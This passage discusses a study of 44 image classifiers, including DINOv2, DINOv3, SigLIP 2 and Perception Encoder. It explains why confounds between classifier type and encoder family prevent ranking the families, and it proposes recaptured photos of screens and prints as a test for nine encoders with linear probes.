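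The 44 classifiers include DINOv2, DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, but the study's results cannot be used to rank the families. The DINO encoders had linear classifiers trained on ImageNet, while the image-text models used their text encoders, so the type of classifier is again confounded with the encoder family. Wei and colleagues note that their collection does not separate the effect of architecture from the effects of pre-training, scale, resolution or how the classifier was built. Their recaptures, which are photographs of screens and prints, would be a useful test for the nine encoders with matching linear probes, because the lighting and camera settings change while the original picture stays the same.
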